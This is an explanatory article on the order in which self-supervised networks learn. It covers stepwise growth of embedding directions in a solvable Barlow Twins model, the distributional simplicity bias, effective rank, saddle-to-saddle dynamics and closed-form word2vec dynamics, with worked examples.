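# The order in which self-supervised models learn: one embedding direction at a time, and simple statistics before complex ones

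## Self-supervised training and two ways to order what it learns

Self-supervised learning trains neural networks on data without labels. Researchers build a task out of the data itself, for instance by hiding a word in a sentence and training the network to fill it in. Because the data already contains the right answers, researchers don't have to pay people to label each photograph "dog" or "truck", and the training set can grow as large as the supply of text or images. Language models go through this kind of training in their first and longest stage, and so do many image models.

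Over the past few years, researchers have reported two patterns in the order in which self-supervised networks learn. One is that a network's outputs start out bunched together and then spread into one new direction after another. The other is that networks rely on simple facts about the data, such as the average colour of an image or how common a word is, before they rely on subtler ones. If these patterns hold widely, someone watching a training run could use them to judge what a network has learned and what it has yet to learn.

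### Four training tasks

An embedding is the vector, or list of numbers, that a network outputs to capture what matters about an input. The network might turn a photograph with 150,000 pixel values into 2,048 numbers, with similar numbers for similar photographs.

**Matching two views.** In joint embedding, the network receives two views of the same thing, such as two random crops of one photograph or a photograph and its caption. Training pushes the two embeddings together. A network could do this by giving every input the same embedding, a failure known as collapse, and methods differ mainly in how they prevent it. *RankMe* (Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues, 2022) divides them into two families. Contrastive methods, such as SimCLR, push the embeddings of different images apart. Non-contrastive methods, such as Barlow Twins and VICReg, control the embeddings as a group, for example by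 penalising coordinates that duplicate one another. Many of these networks consist of an encoder with a smaller network, the projector, on top. Engineers apply the loss to the projector's output but discard the projector after training, so the embeddings people later use are not quite the ones the loss acted on.

**Predicting the embedding of a hidden part.** *From Alignment to Prediction* (2026) describes the three parts of a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). A context encoder embeds the visible part of the input, a target encoder embeds the hidden part, and a predictor tries to predict the hidden part's embedding from the visible part's. *Self-Supervised Learning from Images with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture* (2023) introduced the image version, I-JEPA, which receives one large block of an image and predicts the embeddings of several other blocks. Collapse is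 a danger here too, and designers usually guard against it by using gradients to update the context encoder but not the target encoder. The target encoder's weights may instead be a slow-moving average of the context encoder's weights.

**Predicting missing or next tokens.** A token is a word or a fragment of one. In masked prediction the network fills in hidden tokens from all the visible ones, while in next-token prediction it can use only the tokens that came before. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct token. Measured in bits, it is one for a probability of one half, two for a quarter, and zero for certainty. Text suits this task because it comes divided into meaningful units, while images do not. That difficulty led to much of the work on self-supervision in computer vision, according to the review *Machine Learning* (2025). Some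 image models predict missing pixels or patches, but they typically learn less abstract features than joint-embedding models, according to *A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (2026).

**Removing noise.** *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences* (2025) describes denoising alongside token prediction. In denoising, researchers add random noise to an input and train the network to recover the original. Diffusion models are trained this way at many noise levels, from faint to overwhelming. The trained network can generate a new image by starting from pure noise and removing it a little at a time.

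### How training proceeds

Whatever the task, training adjusts the network's weights to lower a loss, a number that measures how badly the network performs. Gradient descent does this in repeated small steps, each in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. Gradient flow is the idealised version with infinitely small steps. It turns training into a differential equation, dW/dt = −∇L(W), where W stands for the weights and L for the loss. For simple networks, this equation can sometimes be solved exactly.

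Small initialisation means starting with weights close to zero, so all the embeddings begin near a single point. A plateau is a stretch of training in which the loss barely falls. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved partway through training, which lets researchers examine the network at that stage. For example, the research group EleutherAI has published checkpoints for its Pythia language models, which range from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. The checkpoints are close together early in training, when networks change fastest, and further apart later.

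### Counting the directions in a set of embeddings

Suppose a network gives four images the two-number embeddings (3, 3), (−3, −3), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Each coordinate averages zero. Its variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is (9 + 9 + 1 + 1)/4 = 5. The covariance of the two coordinates, which is the average of their product when both means are zero, is (9 + 9 − 1 − 1)/4 = 4. It is positive because the coordinates tend to rise and fall together. The covariance matrix arranges these numbers in two rows, (5, 4) and (4, 5).

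Multiplying this matrix by the vector (1, 1) gives (9, 9), which points the same way and is nine times as long, so (1, 1) is an eigenvector of the matrix with eigenvalue 9. The other eigenvector is (1, −1), which the matrix leaves unchanged, so its eigenvalue is 1. For a covariance matrix, each eigenvalue is the variance of the data along its eigenvector. The four embeddings therefore have nine times as much variance along (1, 1) as along (1, −1). An eigenvector together with its eigenvalue is often called an eigenmode, and the list of all the eigenvalues is the spectrum.

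How many directions do these embeddings occupy? The ordinary rank counts the nonzero eigenvalues, so the answer is two. It would still be two if the smaller eigenvalue were a billionth, which makes the ordinary rank a poor guide in practice. Roy and Vetterli, in *The Effective Rank* (2007), proposed a measure that takes the whole spectrum into account. Applied to a covariance matrix, it works as follows:

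1. Divide each eigenvalue by the sum of them all, giving fractions p₁, p₂ and so on that add up to one.
2. Compute the entropy of these fractions, H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …), which is larger the more even they are.
3. Take the exponential, exp(H).

For the eigenvalues 9 and 1, the fractions are 0.9 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.325 and the effective rank is 1.38. If the same total variance were split evenly, as 5 and 5, the entropy would be ln 2 and the effective rank exactly 2. Del Giudice (2020) describes the measure as the equivalent number of perpendicular dimensions with equal variance in each. To compare it with the ordinary rank, Roy and Vetterli took four variables arranged in a ring and raised the correlation between neighbours. The ordinary rank stays at 4 for any correlation short of perfect, but the effective rank falls from 4 at zero correlation to about 3.1 at 0.5 and about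 1.5 at 0.9.

Papers use two versions of effective rank, which give different numbers. Garrido and colleagues apply the formula to the singular values of the embedding table, which has one row per input. When the embeddings average zero, these singular values are proportional to the square roots of the covariance eigenvalues. In the example, the ratio becomes 3 to 1 instead of 9 to 1, and the effective rank rises from 1.38 to 1.75. Garrido and colleagues call their version RankMe, but *Logic Before Language* (2026) uses the same name for a calculation with eigenvalues. Figures from two papers are comparable only if both used the same version.

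Effective rank also ignores scale. Multiplying every embedding by a thousand leaves it unchanged, so tiny random embeddings at the start of training can have a high effective rank before the network has learned anything. It therefore helps to track the eigenvalues too. A higher effective rank also doesn't necessarily mean a better network. *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* (2026) reports that training the small language model Qwen3-0.6B on duplicated data made its loss on held-out text 75% worse than in a healthy run, while the effective rank of the covariance matrix nearly doubled. Still, effective rank takes little compute and needs no labels, which makes it convenient for comparing checkpoints. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) uses it this way on two open model families, Pythia and OLMo-2.

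### The order of a statistic

A mean is a first-order statistic because it averages one variable at a time. A covariance is second-order because it averages the product of two variables, an average of the product of three variables is third-order, and so on. These averages are called moments. A variable counts each time it appears in the product, so the average of x⁴ is a fourth-order moment even though it involves only one variable.

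Very different distributions can have the same low-order moments. A standard Gaussian variable (a bell curve) and a fair coin with faces marked +1 and −1 both have mean 0 and variance 1, so a method that uses only means and variances cannot tell them apart. Their third moments are also both 0, because both distributions are symmetric about 0. They differ in the fourth moment, which is 1 for the coin, since (+1)⁴ and (−1)⁴ both equal 1, and 3 for the Gaussian, because it occasionally produces large values and the fourth power magnifies them.

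A cumulant is what remains of a moment after removing the part that lower orders already account for. For a variable with mean 0 and variance 1, the fourth cumulant is the fourth moment minus 3, which is 0 for the Gaussian and −2 for the coin. All of a Gaussian's cumulants beyond the second are zero, so researchers often draw artificial data from a Gaussian when they want realistic means and covariances but no further structure.

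In images, first-order statistics include the average brightness at each pixel position, and second-order statistics describe how pairs of pixels vary together. The outline of an ear involves higher-order statistics because it depends on many pixels at once.

For text, the natural statistics are counts of n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive tokens. Compare a long alternating string, ABABAB..., with a long random string of equally many As and Bs. Both have the same unigram (single-letter) frequencies, half A and half B, but their bigram (letter-pair) frequencies differ. The alternating string contains only AB and BA, while in the random string AA, AB, BA and BB each make up about a quarter of the pairs. A model that uses only unigram frequencies has a loss of one bit per letter on either string. A model that also uses the alternating string's bigram frequencies can predict that string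 perfectly after its first letter, but no model can do better than about one bit per letter on the random string.

Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) proved in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* that these counts are moments once each token is written as a vector. If we write A as (1, 0) and B as (0, 1), the string AB becomes (1, 0, 0, 1). The product of the first and fourth entries is 1 if a string begins with AB and 0 otherwise, so its average over many strings is the probability of starting with AB. A bigram frequency is therefore a second-order moment, and the frequencies of longer n-grams are higher-order moments. The theorem also covers tokens that are not next to each other, as in "the … dog", but Belrose and colleagues left these patterns out of their experiments because they would have needed too much memory and storage.

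### Two separate claims

Simon, Knutins and colleagues (2023) claim in *On the Stepwise Nature of Self-Supervised Learning* that embeddings gain directions in order of eigenvalue, largest first. They derived this from a simplified joint-embedding model that they could solve exactly, then looked for the same pattern in deep networks. The eigenvalues that set the order belong to a matrix built from the training data, not to the embeddings' covariance matrix, whose eigenvalues grow during training as each direction is learned. A companion article, Imbue's *On the Stepwise Nature of Self-Supervised Learning* (2023), shows the embeddings starting as a point, stretching into a curve and then opening into a surface, with a drop in the loss at each stage. The first few directions sometimes correspond to simple properties such as the hue or saturation of an image's average colour.

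The distributional simplicity bias is the claim that models use low-order statistics of their data before higher-order ones. A model uses statistics up to a given order if changing them changes its answers, while erasing all higher-order statistics does little harm. Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) first proposed the bias in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, for image classifiers trained with labels. Belrose and colleagues later extended it to self-supervised learning with Pythia, which learns by next-token prediction.

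Both claims say that simple things are learned first, but one is about the order of embedding directions and the other is about the order of statistics in the data. In the linear model of Simon and colleagues, the matrix consists entirely of second-order statistics, so every step uses statistics of the same order. If the data were purely Gaussian, the distributional simplicity bias would apply only to the means and covariances, yet the embeddings could still gain dozens of directions one by one. A network can also learn statistics in order without gaining more directions. Refinetti and colleagues analysed a single neuron, whose output is one number and can't have a second direction, and it still moved from means to covariances and then to higher-order statistics.

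Evidence for one claim is therefore not automatically evidence for the other. In *Position*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish the distributional simplicity bias from spectral bias, which they define as the tendency of networks to fit slowly varying functions before rapidly varying ones. They write that neither is a straightforward generalisation of the other. Imbue uses "spectral bias" more broadly, for any preference for directions with large eigenvalues, and counts stepwise learning as a case of it.

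The two claims also need different experiments. To check the order of directions, researchers track the eigenvalues of the embeddings during training and see whether they rise one after another. To check the order of statistics, they can test checkpoints on altered or artificial data in which only the low-order statistics are realistic, and see how far into training the network still performs well on it.

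## A solvable model whose embeddings gain one direction at a time

Simon and colleagues solved a version of Barlow Twins with a single matrix in place of the deep network. This model is far too simple to recognise objects in photographs, but it gives exact formulas for when each direction appears and how quickly it grows, and it shows which directions training leaves out.

### The model and its loss

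The training data are n pairs of views, x and x′, where each view is a list of m numbers. The model has one trainable part, a matrix W with d rows and m columns. It multiplies each view by W, so the embedding of x is Wx, a list of d numbers.

Barlow Twins compares the embeddings of the two views through a d × d matrix C. The entry in row i and column k is the average, over all pairs, of coordinate i of one view's embedding times coordinate k of the other's. The loss is the sum of the squared differences between C and the identity matrix I, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere:

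L = ‖C − I‖²

A one on the diagonal means that a coordinate varies across the data and agrees between the two views, and a zero off the diagonal means that two coordinates don't duplicate each other. If the model gave every input the embedding zero, C would be zero and the loss would be d, so the loss penalises this kind of collapse. Simon and colleagues simplified the original loss slightly by giving all entries of C equal weight, averaging over both orderings of the views, and dropping a normalisation step.

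Because the embeddings are linear in the data, W can move outside the average:

C = WΓWᵀ, where Γ is the average of (xx′ᵀ + x′xᵀ)/2

Here ᵀ marks the transpose, and Γ depends only on the data. For any unit vector v in the input space, vᵀΓv is the average of (v·x)(v·x′). This average is large when the inputs vary a lot along v and the two views have similar components along it. Suppose random crops preserve an image's overall brightness but scramble which of two neighbouring pixels is lighter. The average is then large for brightness but close to zero for the difference between the two pixels, however much that difference varies. The eigenvectors of Γ are the directions that the model can learn, and their eigenvalues γ₁, γ₂ and so on, in decreasing order, determine when it learns each one.

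### One equation for each direction

Gradient flow on this loss gives

dW/dt = −4(WΓWᵀ − I)WΓ

This equation is hard to solve in general because every entry of W affects the others. Simon and colleagues therefore began with a special case, the aligned start. In an aligned start, W responds only to the top d eigenvectors of Γ, and it sends each of them to its own output direction, perpendicular to the rest. Each eigenvector has a strength s, the factor by which W stretches it. Substituting this form into the equation shows that the eigenvectors and output directions stay fixed while each strength changes independently:

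ds/dt = 4γs(1 − γs²)

The formula becomes simpler in terms of λ = γs², which is the eigenvalue of C for that direction. Since dλ/dt = 2γs × ds/dt,

dλ/dt = 8γλ(1 − λ)

This is the logistic equation, which also describes a population growing in a limited space. While λ is tiny, the factor 1 − λ is close to one and λ grows exponentially at rate 8γ. As λ approaches one, the growth stops. If γ is negative, meaning the two views tend to disagree, s shrinks to zero and the model never learns that direction.

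The loss is now the sum of (1 − λ)² over the d directions. A direction contributes about one before the model learns it and about zero afterwards, so between steps the loss is close to the number of directions the model has not yet learned.

The logistic equation has an exact solution, λ(t) = 1/(1 + (1/λ(0) − 1)e^(−8γt)). From a small start, λ reaches one half at about

τ = −log(s(0)²γ)/(8γ)

where log is the natural logarithm and time is the learning rate multiplied by the number of training steps. The eigenvalue in the denominator matters most. Halving γ roughly doubles the wait, while making the start ten times smaller adds only about 0.58/γ.

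### A worked example

Suppose a model has three outputs, with eigenvalues of 1, 0.5 and 0.1, and every strength starts at s(0) = 0.001. For γ = 1, s(0)²γ is one millionth, whose natural logarithm is −13.8, so τ = 13.8/8 ≈ 1.7. The same calculation gives τ ≈ 3.6 for γ = 0.5 and τ ≈ 20 for γ = 0.1.

The logistic equation also determines how long each rise takes. The ratio λ/(1 − λ) grows by a factor of e^(8γt) in time t. As λ rises from 10% to 90%, the ratio increases 81-fold, from 1/9 to 9, so the rise takes log(81)/(8γ), or about 0.55/γ.

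| Eigenvalue γ | λ reaches 10% | λ reaches 50% (τ) | λ reaches 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 3.1 | 3.6 | 4.2 |
| 0.1 | 17.4 | 20.1 | 22.9 |

The loss starts near 3 and falls to about 2, then 1, then 0. It barely moves between times 4.2 and 17.4, so someone who looked only at the loss at time 10 might conclude that training had finished, even though the model had not yet learned a third of the directions. Simon and colleagues suggest that self-supervised training usually takes many more steps than supervised training because directions with small eigenvalues take a long time to learn.

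### When steps merge

Two steps look separate only if one direction has nearly finished growing before the next starts growing quickly. With eigenvalues of 1 and 0.95 and the same starting value of 0.001, the two values of τ are 1.73 and 1.82. They are only about 0.1 apart, but each rise takes more than 0.5. When the first direction reaches 90% of its final value, the second is at 79%, so the loss falls by two in one smooth drop. The second direction stays below 10% until the first passes 90% only if its eigenvalue is less than about 0.74 times the first one's.

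A smaller starting value lengthens the wait before each rise but not the rise itself, which makes the steps sharper. With s(0) = 10⁻⁷, the second eigenvalue can be as high as about 0.88 times the first before the two steps overlap. A large starting value shortens the waits, so steps overlap more easily. With s(0) = 0.3, the direction with γ = 1 begins at λ = 0.09, so there is no initial plateau. It reaches 90% at time 0.56, but the direction with γ = 0.5 has already passed 10% at time 0.21. Only the direction with γ = 0.1 still rises visibly later, between times 3.1 and 8.6.

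The overall shape of the spectrum also affects how the loss falls. Suppose the eigenvalues are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, again with s(0) = 0.001. Successive values of τ are about 2 apart, but each rise takes longer than the one before. From the fourth direction onwards, a rise takes longer than the gap to the next one, so the loss declines smoothly even though the model still learns the directions in order. A smooth loss curve is therefore not evidence against ordered learning. These calculations assume plain gradient descent; optimisers that rescale their updates, such as Muon, follow different dynamics.

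### From an aligned start to a random one

In practice, networks start with random weights, so each output mixes all the eigenvectors of Γ. Simon and colleagues argue that if these weights are small enough, training soon looks as though it had started with weights aligned to those eigenvectors.

Early on, WΓWᵀ is negligible and the equation reduces to dW/dt = 4WΓ. The part of W that responds to each eigenvector then grows as e^(4γt), so the part with the largest eigenvalue soon becomes much larger than the rest. It grows along its initial output direction. Once its λ reaches one, nothing else can grow much along that direction, because further growth would raise the loss. The second eigenvector's part can then grow only along the remaining output directions. This repeats until the model has used all d output directions.

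The match isn't perfect, because some of the second eigenvector's part remains along the first output direction. Simon and colleagues estimate this leftover as roughly α^(1 − γ₂/γ₁), where α is the scale of the initial weights. For α = 0.001, it is about 0.03 when the eigenvalues are 1 and 0.5, but about 0.7 when they are 1 and 0.95. Close eigenvalues therefore merge the steps and also weaken the argument that a random start behaves like an aligned one. For any fixed set of distinct eigenvalues, though, the leftover vanishes as α goes to zero.

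Simon and colleagues proved the formulas for the aligned start but derived the result for random starts informally. They labelled it a "Result" rather than a theorem and conjectured that a formal proof is possible. *Infinite Width Limits of Self Supervised Neural Networks* (Fleissner, Anil and Ghoshdastidar, 2024) still listed whether gradient flow reaches the predicted solution from a random start as an open question.

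The numerical evidence is good, however. Simon and colleagues took 500 images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, and cut two random 20 × 20 crops from each. With three colour values per pixel, each crop had 1,200 numbers. They trained a linear model with 10 outputs, drawing its initial weights at random with a standard deviation of 10⁻⁷. The loss should start near 10 and drop by one at each predicted τ, and the measured loss and eigenvalues closely followed the predicted curves. In a smaller test with three outputs and five input dimensions, the individual entries of W also closely matched the approximation. These simulations support the informal step in the argument, but only for linear models. In the same paper, they separately tested whether deep networks behave the same way, using ResNets, a common family of image networks.

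### Which solution training reaches

The loss is zero whenever WΓWᵀ = I, which many matrices satisfy. W can use any d eigenvectors with positive eigenvalues, as long as it gives each a strength of 1/√γ. In the earlier example with eigenvalues 1, 0.5 and 0.1, a model with only two outputs could reach zero loss with any two of the three eigenvectors.

These solutions differ in the norm of W. The squared norm, which is the sum of W's squared entries, equals the sum of 1/γ over the chosen eigenvectors. This is 1 + 2 = 3 for the first pair, 1 + 10 = 11 for the second and 2 + 10 = 12 for the third. Simon and colleagues proved that the zero-loss solutions with the smallest norm are those that use the top d eigenvectors. When W starts small, training reaches one of these solutions because the top directions grow fastest and fill all the outputs first. The loss is then zero and the gradient vanishes,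 so the model never learns the remaining directions.

Two models can both reach zero loss but learn different things. If a later task depends on the third eigenvector, a model that used the first and third could support it, but a model that used the first two could not. Earlier analyses of self-supervised learning often looked for the embeddings that minimise a loss, without following how training reaches them. When many solutions tie, that approach needs another rule to choose among them. In this model, the order of learning determines which solution training reaches, up to a rotation. Rotating all the embeddings together leaves the loss unchanged, but a linear classifier trained on the embeddings can undo the rotation.

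A model with d outputs can learn at most d directions, one at each step. It never learns directions later in the order, however long training continues.

### Kernels and very wide networks

The model can also work on features of the input instead of raw pixels. A fixed function φ turns each input x into a list of features, and training adjusts only a matrix W applied to φ(x). All the formulas still hold with φ(x) in place of x. The list may be extremely long or even infinite, but we can avoid writing it out by using a kernel, a function K(x, x′) = φ(x)·φ(x′) that gives the similarity of two inputs directly.

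Simon and colleagues rewrote their solution so that it uses only kernel values. They used the n pairs of views to build a 2n × 2n matrix with the same nonzero eigenvalues as Γ. The top d eigenvectors of this matrix determine the final embeddings. A researcher can therefore calculate the order of learning and the final embeddings from a kernel and a set of image pairs, without training anything. The same formulas cover pairs of an image and a caption, with one network for images and another for captions.

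The neural tangent kernel connects this model to neural networks. When a network's weights change slightly, its output changes by approximately the gradient of the output with respect to the weights, times the weight change. If φ(x) is that gradient, the resulting kernel is the neural tangent kernel. In ordinary supervised learning, the weights of a very wide network with suitably scaled initial values move so little that this kernel stays almost constant. The network then trains like a linear model with fixed features.

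Simon and colleagues assumed that the same holds for Barlow Twins. The assumption needed justification because earlier work had shown that the kernel does change during training with some contrastive losses. Fleissner and colleagues proved the assumption for Barlow Twins networks with one hidden layer, showing that the total change in the kernel shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the network's width. In their experiments on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the kernel barely changed once the hidden layer had about 1,000 neurons.

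But their proof assumes the loss starts below 1, and a ten-output model that starts near zero has a loss near 10. So the theorem mostly doesn't cover the near-zero starts that produce clear steps. Fleissner and colleagues think the assumption is probably unnecessary, and they did not impose it in their experiments, but they had no proof without it.

The kernel version also resembles principal component analysis (PCA), a much older technique that keeps the top eigenvectors of the data's covariance matrix. Kernel PCA does the same with the covariance of a kernel's features. If the two views of every image are identical, the model of Simon and colleagues learns the top eigenvectors of the original kernel matrix, as kernel PCA does. If the views differ, it favours directions that vary across images but stay similar between the two views of each image. Simon and colleagues propose kernel PCA as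 a simple stand-in for self-supervised learning, much as theorists use kernel regression as a stand-in for supervised learning. However, kernel PCA computes all its directions in one calculation, while gradient descent learns them over time.

### Deep linear networks, where depth produces the steps

Researchers had already found similar steps in supervised learning, where they have a different cause. A deep linear network multiplies its input by several matrices in a row. The product of these matrices is itself a matrix, so the network can compute only what a single matrix could, but it learns differently.

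Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved the training of such networks for inputs whose coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance. They split the relationship between inputs and correct outputs into independent directions, each with a strength c. If u is the strength that the network has learned so far in one direction, D is the number of matrices, and all the layers start with equal strength, then in suitable units of time

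du/dt = D × u^(2 − 2/D) × (c − u)

With one matrix, this is du/dt = c − u. All directions start growing at once and get halfway to their final values after 0.69 units of time, whatever their strength. With two matrices, it is du/dt = 2u(c − u), another logistic equation. Starting from u = 10⁻⁶, a direction of strength 1 gets halfway at time 6.9, and a direction of strength 0.5 at time 13.1. Adding the second matrix therefore creates both the plateaus and the order in which the directions are learned.

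This happens because u is now the product of two weights, one from each layer. The gradient for each weight is proportional to the other weight, so both change slowly when both are tiny. The Barlow Twins model has only one matrix, but it appears twice in WΓWᵀ, which has much the same effect. Changing the sign of s leaves the loss (1 − γs²)² unchanged, so the loss curve is flat at s = 0 and s grows slowly at first. The squared error of a one-matrix supervised model lacks this symmetry and has a nonzero slope at zero. This is also why Simon and colleagues expect steps from very wide networks trained with Barlow Twins but not from the same networks trained on labels.

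In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018), Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli used the two-matrix model to explain why children and neural networks tend to learn broad categories before narrow ones. In one example, a network learns the properties of a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. The distinction between animals and plants accounts for more of the data than the distinction between birds and fish, so it has a larger strength and the network learns it sooner. In the 2013 paper, Saxe and colleagues had also simulated a nonlinear network and found similar curves, but they warned that the similarity probably depends on the task.

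### Moving from one saddle point to the next

A saddle point is a point where the gradient is zero but the loss can still fall in some direction, like the top of a mountain pass. The Barlow Twins model with three outputs has one at λ = (1, 0, 0). There, the first direction is fully learned and the other two are exactly zero, so they stay at zero. But if the second direction moves even slightly away from zero, it grows and the loss falls.

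A training run with a small initialization starts near (0, 0, 0), where the gradient is zero. It then passes close to (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0) before ending at (1, 1, 1). Training becomes very slow near each saddle point because the gradient there is small, though the run never lands exactly on one. The loss plateaus while the run is near a saddle point and drops as the run moves away.

*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks* (Jacot, Ged and colleagues, 2021) finds that in supervised networks, the size of the initial weights determines whether this movement happens. With larger initial weights, a very wide network starts close to a solution and far from any saddle point. Its tangent kernel stays almost fixed, and the loss falls without plateaus. With smaller weights, the network starts near a saddle point, and the plateaus grow longer as the network gets wider. In one run, a network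 of four matrices was trained to reconstruct a 10 × 10 matrix of rank 3 from some of its entries, and the loss showed three plateaus.

The two kinds of training also produce different solutions. When Jacot and colleagues trained networks on a fifth of the entries in a 30 × 30 table of rank 1, those with small initial weights predicted the rest almost perfectly. Networks with large initial weights learned solutions of nearly full rank and predicted the missing entries no better than guessing zero everywhere.

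This result makes it harder to extend the linear Barlow Twins model to real deep networks. The model requires outputs that start near zero and a kernel that stays fixed. But the simplest way to make a deep network's outputs small is to shrink all its weights, and then the kernel changes a lot during training. If such a network learns in steps, the loss and the depth may both contribute to them, and the fixed-kernel formulas may not predict their timing.

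Proofs also cover only part of the process seen in simulations. Jacot and colleagues proved that a network with very small initial weights leaves the origin and approaches a saddle point of rank 1. For networks with more than three matrices, they could guarantee this only with a probability of at least one half. They conjectured that the rank then keeps rising from one saddle point to the next. This is hard to prove because a run might approach the second saddle point from an unfavorable direction, and because the loss has a different shape there than at the origin.

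### The first escape in nonlinear networks

Most practical networks apply a nonlinear function between layers, commonly the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2025) analysed how ReLU networks leave the saddle point at the origin. They proved that in the optimal escape direction, the combination of weights along which a network escapes fastest, the weight matrices of later layers are approximately rank 1. The second singular value of layer ℓ is at most ℓ^(−1/4) times the first, up to a constant that depends on the data.

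That bound tightens slowly. The fourth root of 16 is only 2, and once the constant is included, the bound is weak for networks of ordinary depth. The experiments are more encouraging. Bantzis and colleagues trained a six-layer network on MNIST from small initial weights and saw one dominant singular value in every layer after the first escape, most clearly in layers four to six. A second emerged towards the end of training, as expected if rank rises steadily.

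They also found an exception for eight points spaced evenly around a circle, with targets alternating between +1 and −1. The fastest escape for a three-layer network on this data uses a first layer of rank 2. Its speed is 0.5, compared with about 0.41 for the best escape in which every layer has rank 1. Wider networks were more likely to escape this faster way. So even the first step of a ReLU network can involve more than one direction in its early layers.

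The theorem doesn't directly apply to Barlow Twins because it assumes that, near zero, the loss changes in proportion to the network's outputs. The Barlow Twins loss depends on products of outputs, so its gradient with respect to the outputs is zero when they are all zero. A proof for deep self-supervised networks would need a different approximation.

*A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (Rawal and DeWeese, 2026) studies supervised networks with smooth nonlinear functions. It shows that the length of the first plateau depends on how many layers start with small weights, not on the total number of layers. If r layers start at a small scale ε and the rest at an ordinary scale, the plateau's length doesn't depend on ε for r = 1, grows as log(1/ε) for r = 2, and grows as 1/ε^(r − 2) for larger r. With ε = 0.01, 1/ε^(r − 2) is 100 for three small layers and 10,000 for four.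 The length of a plateau therefore depends on the initialisation as well as on the difficulty of what the network learns next.

Rawal and DeWeese also considered a target with several nonlinear features and a network with a single output. The features all began to grow together rather than one after another, in proportions that the target and the input data fixed in advance. One plateau followed by one drop can therefore mean that the network learned several features at once, at least when it has only one output.

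Both results cover only the first escape. Bantzis and colleagues only conjecture about later saddle points, and *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) describes establishing saddle-to-saddle dynamics over the whole of training as an open problem, especially for deeper networks.

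## Solvable models of word embeddings and of networks that predict their own embeddings

Simon and colleagues solved a model of Barlow Twins, which learns from pairs of images. Researchers have since solved simplified versions of two other self-supervised tasks. One trains word embeddings on text, and its solution is much like the one for Barlow Twins. The other trains a network to predict its own embeddings, as a JEPA does. In that model, the network may never learn some embedding directions, however long it trains.

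### From word counts to a matrix

word2vec, an algorithm from 2013, gives each word in a vocabulary its own embedding. Training compares words two at a time through the dot product z of their embeddings. For two words that occur near each other in the text, the loss is log(1 + e^(−z)), which falls as z rises. For two words drawn at random, it is log(1 + e^z), which falls as z drops. Words that keep similar company therefore end up with similar embeddings.

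With unlimited coordinates, the best z for each pair would be the logarithm of the ratio between how often the two words occur together and how often they would by chance. But an embedding has a few hundred coordinates and the vocabulary has many thousands of words, so training can only approximate these values. Nobody had worked out which approximation it reaches. *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models* (Karkada, Simon and colleagues, 2025) derives the approximation for a slightly different loss that can be solved.

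They replaced each logarithm with its expansion around z = 0, log(1 + e^(−z)) ≈ log 2 − z/2 + z²/8. The approximation is called quartic because z is a product of two embeddings, so z² contains fourth powers of the weights. For one pair of words, let a be the frequency with which they occur together and b the frequency expected by chance, each multiplied by an adjustable weight. Apart from constants, the pair's loss is

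a(z²/4 − z) + b(z²/4 + z) = ((a + b)/4)(z − m)² + constant, where m = 2(a − b)/(a + b)

So training pushes z toward m. With equal weights, m is 1 for words that occur together three times as often as by chance, 0 for words that occur together as often as by chance, and −2 for words that never occur together. The logarithm gives 1.10, 0 and minus infinity in these cases.

The values of m for all pairs form a matrix M. If the weights make a + b the same for every pair, the whole loss becomes a constant times

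‖WWᵀ − M‖²

where W has one row per word. Training is now a matrix factorisation: it looks for a narrow matrix W whose product with its own transpose is close to M. The required weights play down very common words such as "the". word2vec's usual settings do something similar by skipping many occurrences of common words.

From here the mathematics follows the Barlow Twins model. If W starts out aligned with the eigenvectors of M, the variance v of the embeddings along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ obeys

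dv/dt = v(λ − v)

Each direction again grows logistically and independently of the others, but v now levels off at λ instead of one. It reaches λ/2 at about time log(λ/v(0))/λ, so directions with larger eigenvalues are learned first. Learning a direction lowers the loss in proportion to λ². A direction with a tenth of the first one's eigenvalue therefore lowers the loss by only a hundredth as much, so late steps can be nearly invisible in the loss curve.

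For example, a language might have four equally common words: cat, dog, oak and rose. Suppose each word occurs near itself twice as often as expected by chance, near the other word of its kind as often as expected, and near each word of the other kind half as often as expected. The corresponding entries of M are 2/3, 0 and −2/3. The direction that separates animals from plants has the largest eigenvalue, 2. The directions that separate cat from dog and oak from rose each have eigenvalue 2/3. If v(0) is one millionth, the model learns animals versus plants at about time 7 and the two finer distinctions together at about time 20. It never learns the fourth direction, because that direction's eigenvalue is −2/3 and WWᵀ cannot have negative eigenvalues.

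Real text seems to have a similar layout. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) used WordNet, a database that arranges words in a tree of categories. The average entry of M was positive for words close together in the tree and fell quickly towards zero as the distance between them grew.

Karkada and colleagues give an informal argument, similar to that of Simon and colleagues, that randomly initialized weights soon align with the top eigenvectors if they start small enough. The argument requires no assumptions about how the text is distributed.

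### The match with word2vec

Karkada and colleagues trained both word2vec and their approximation on two billion words of English Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words and 200 coordinates per embedding. The predicted growth curves fitted the approximate model well, even though the experiment used word2vec's standard, fairly large initial weights and small random batches of data. In word2vec itself, the directions mixed slightly during training, but training followed a similar course overall.

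They also tested the finished embeddings on analogies such as "man is to woman as king is to what?", which a model answers by adding and subtracting embeddings.

| Embeddings | Analogies correct |
|---|---|
| word2vec | 68.0% |
| Quartic approximation, trained by gradient descent | 65.1% |
| Top eigenvectors of M, computed directly | 66.3% |
| Factorisation of the logarithm matrix, negative entries set to zero | 50.6% |
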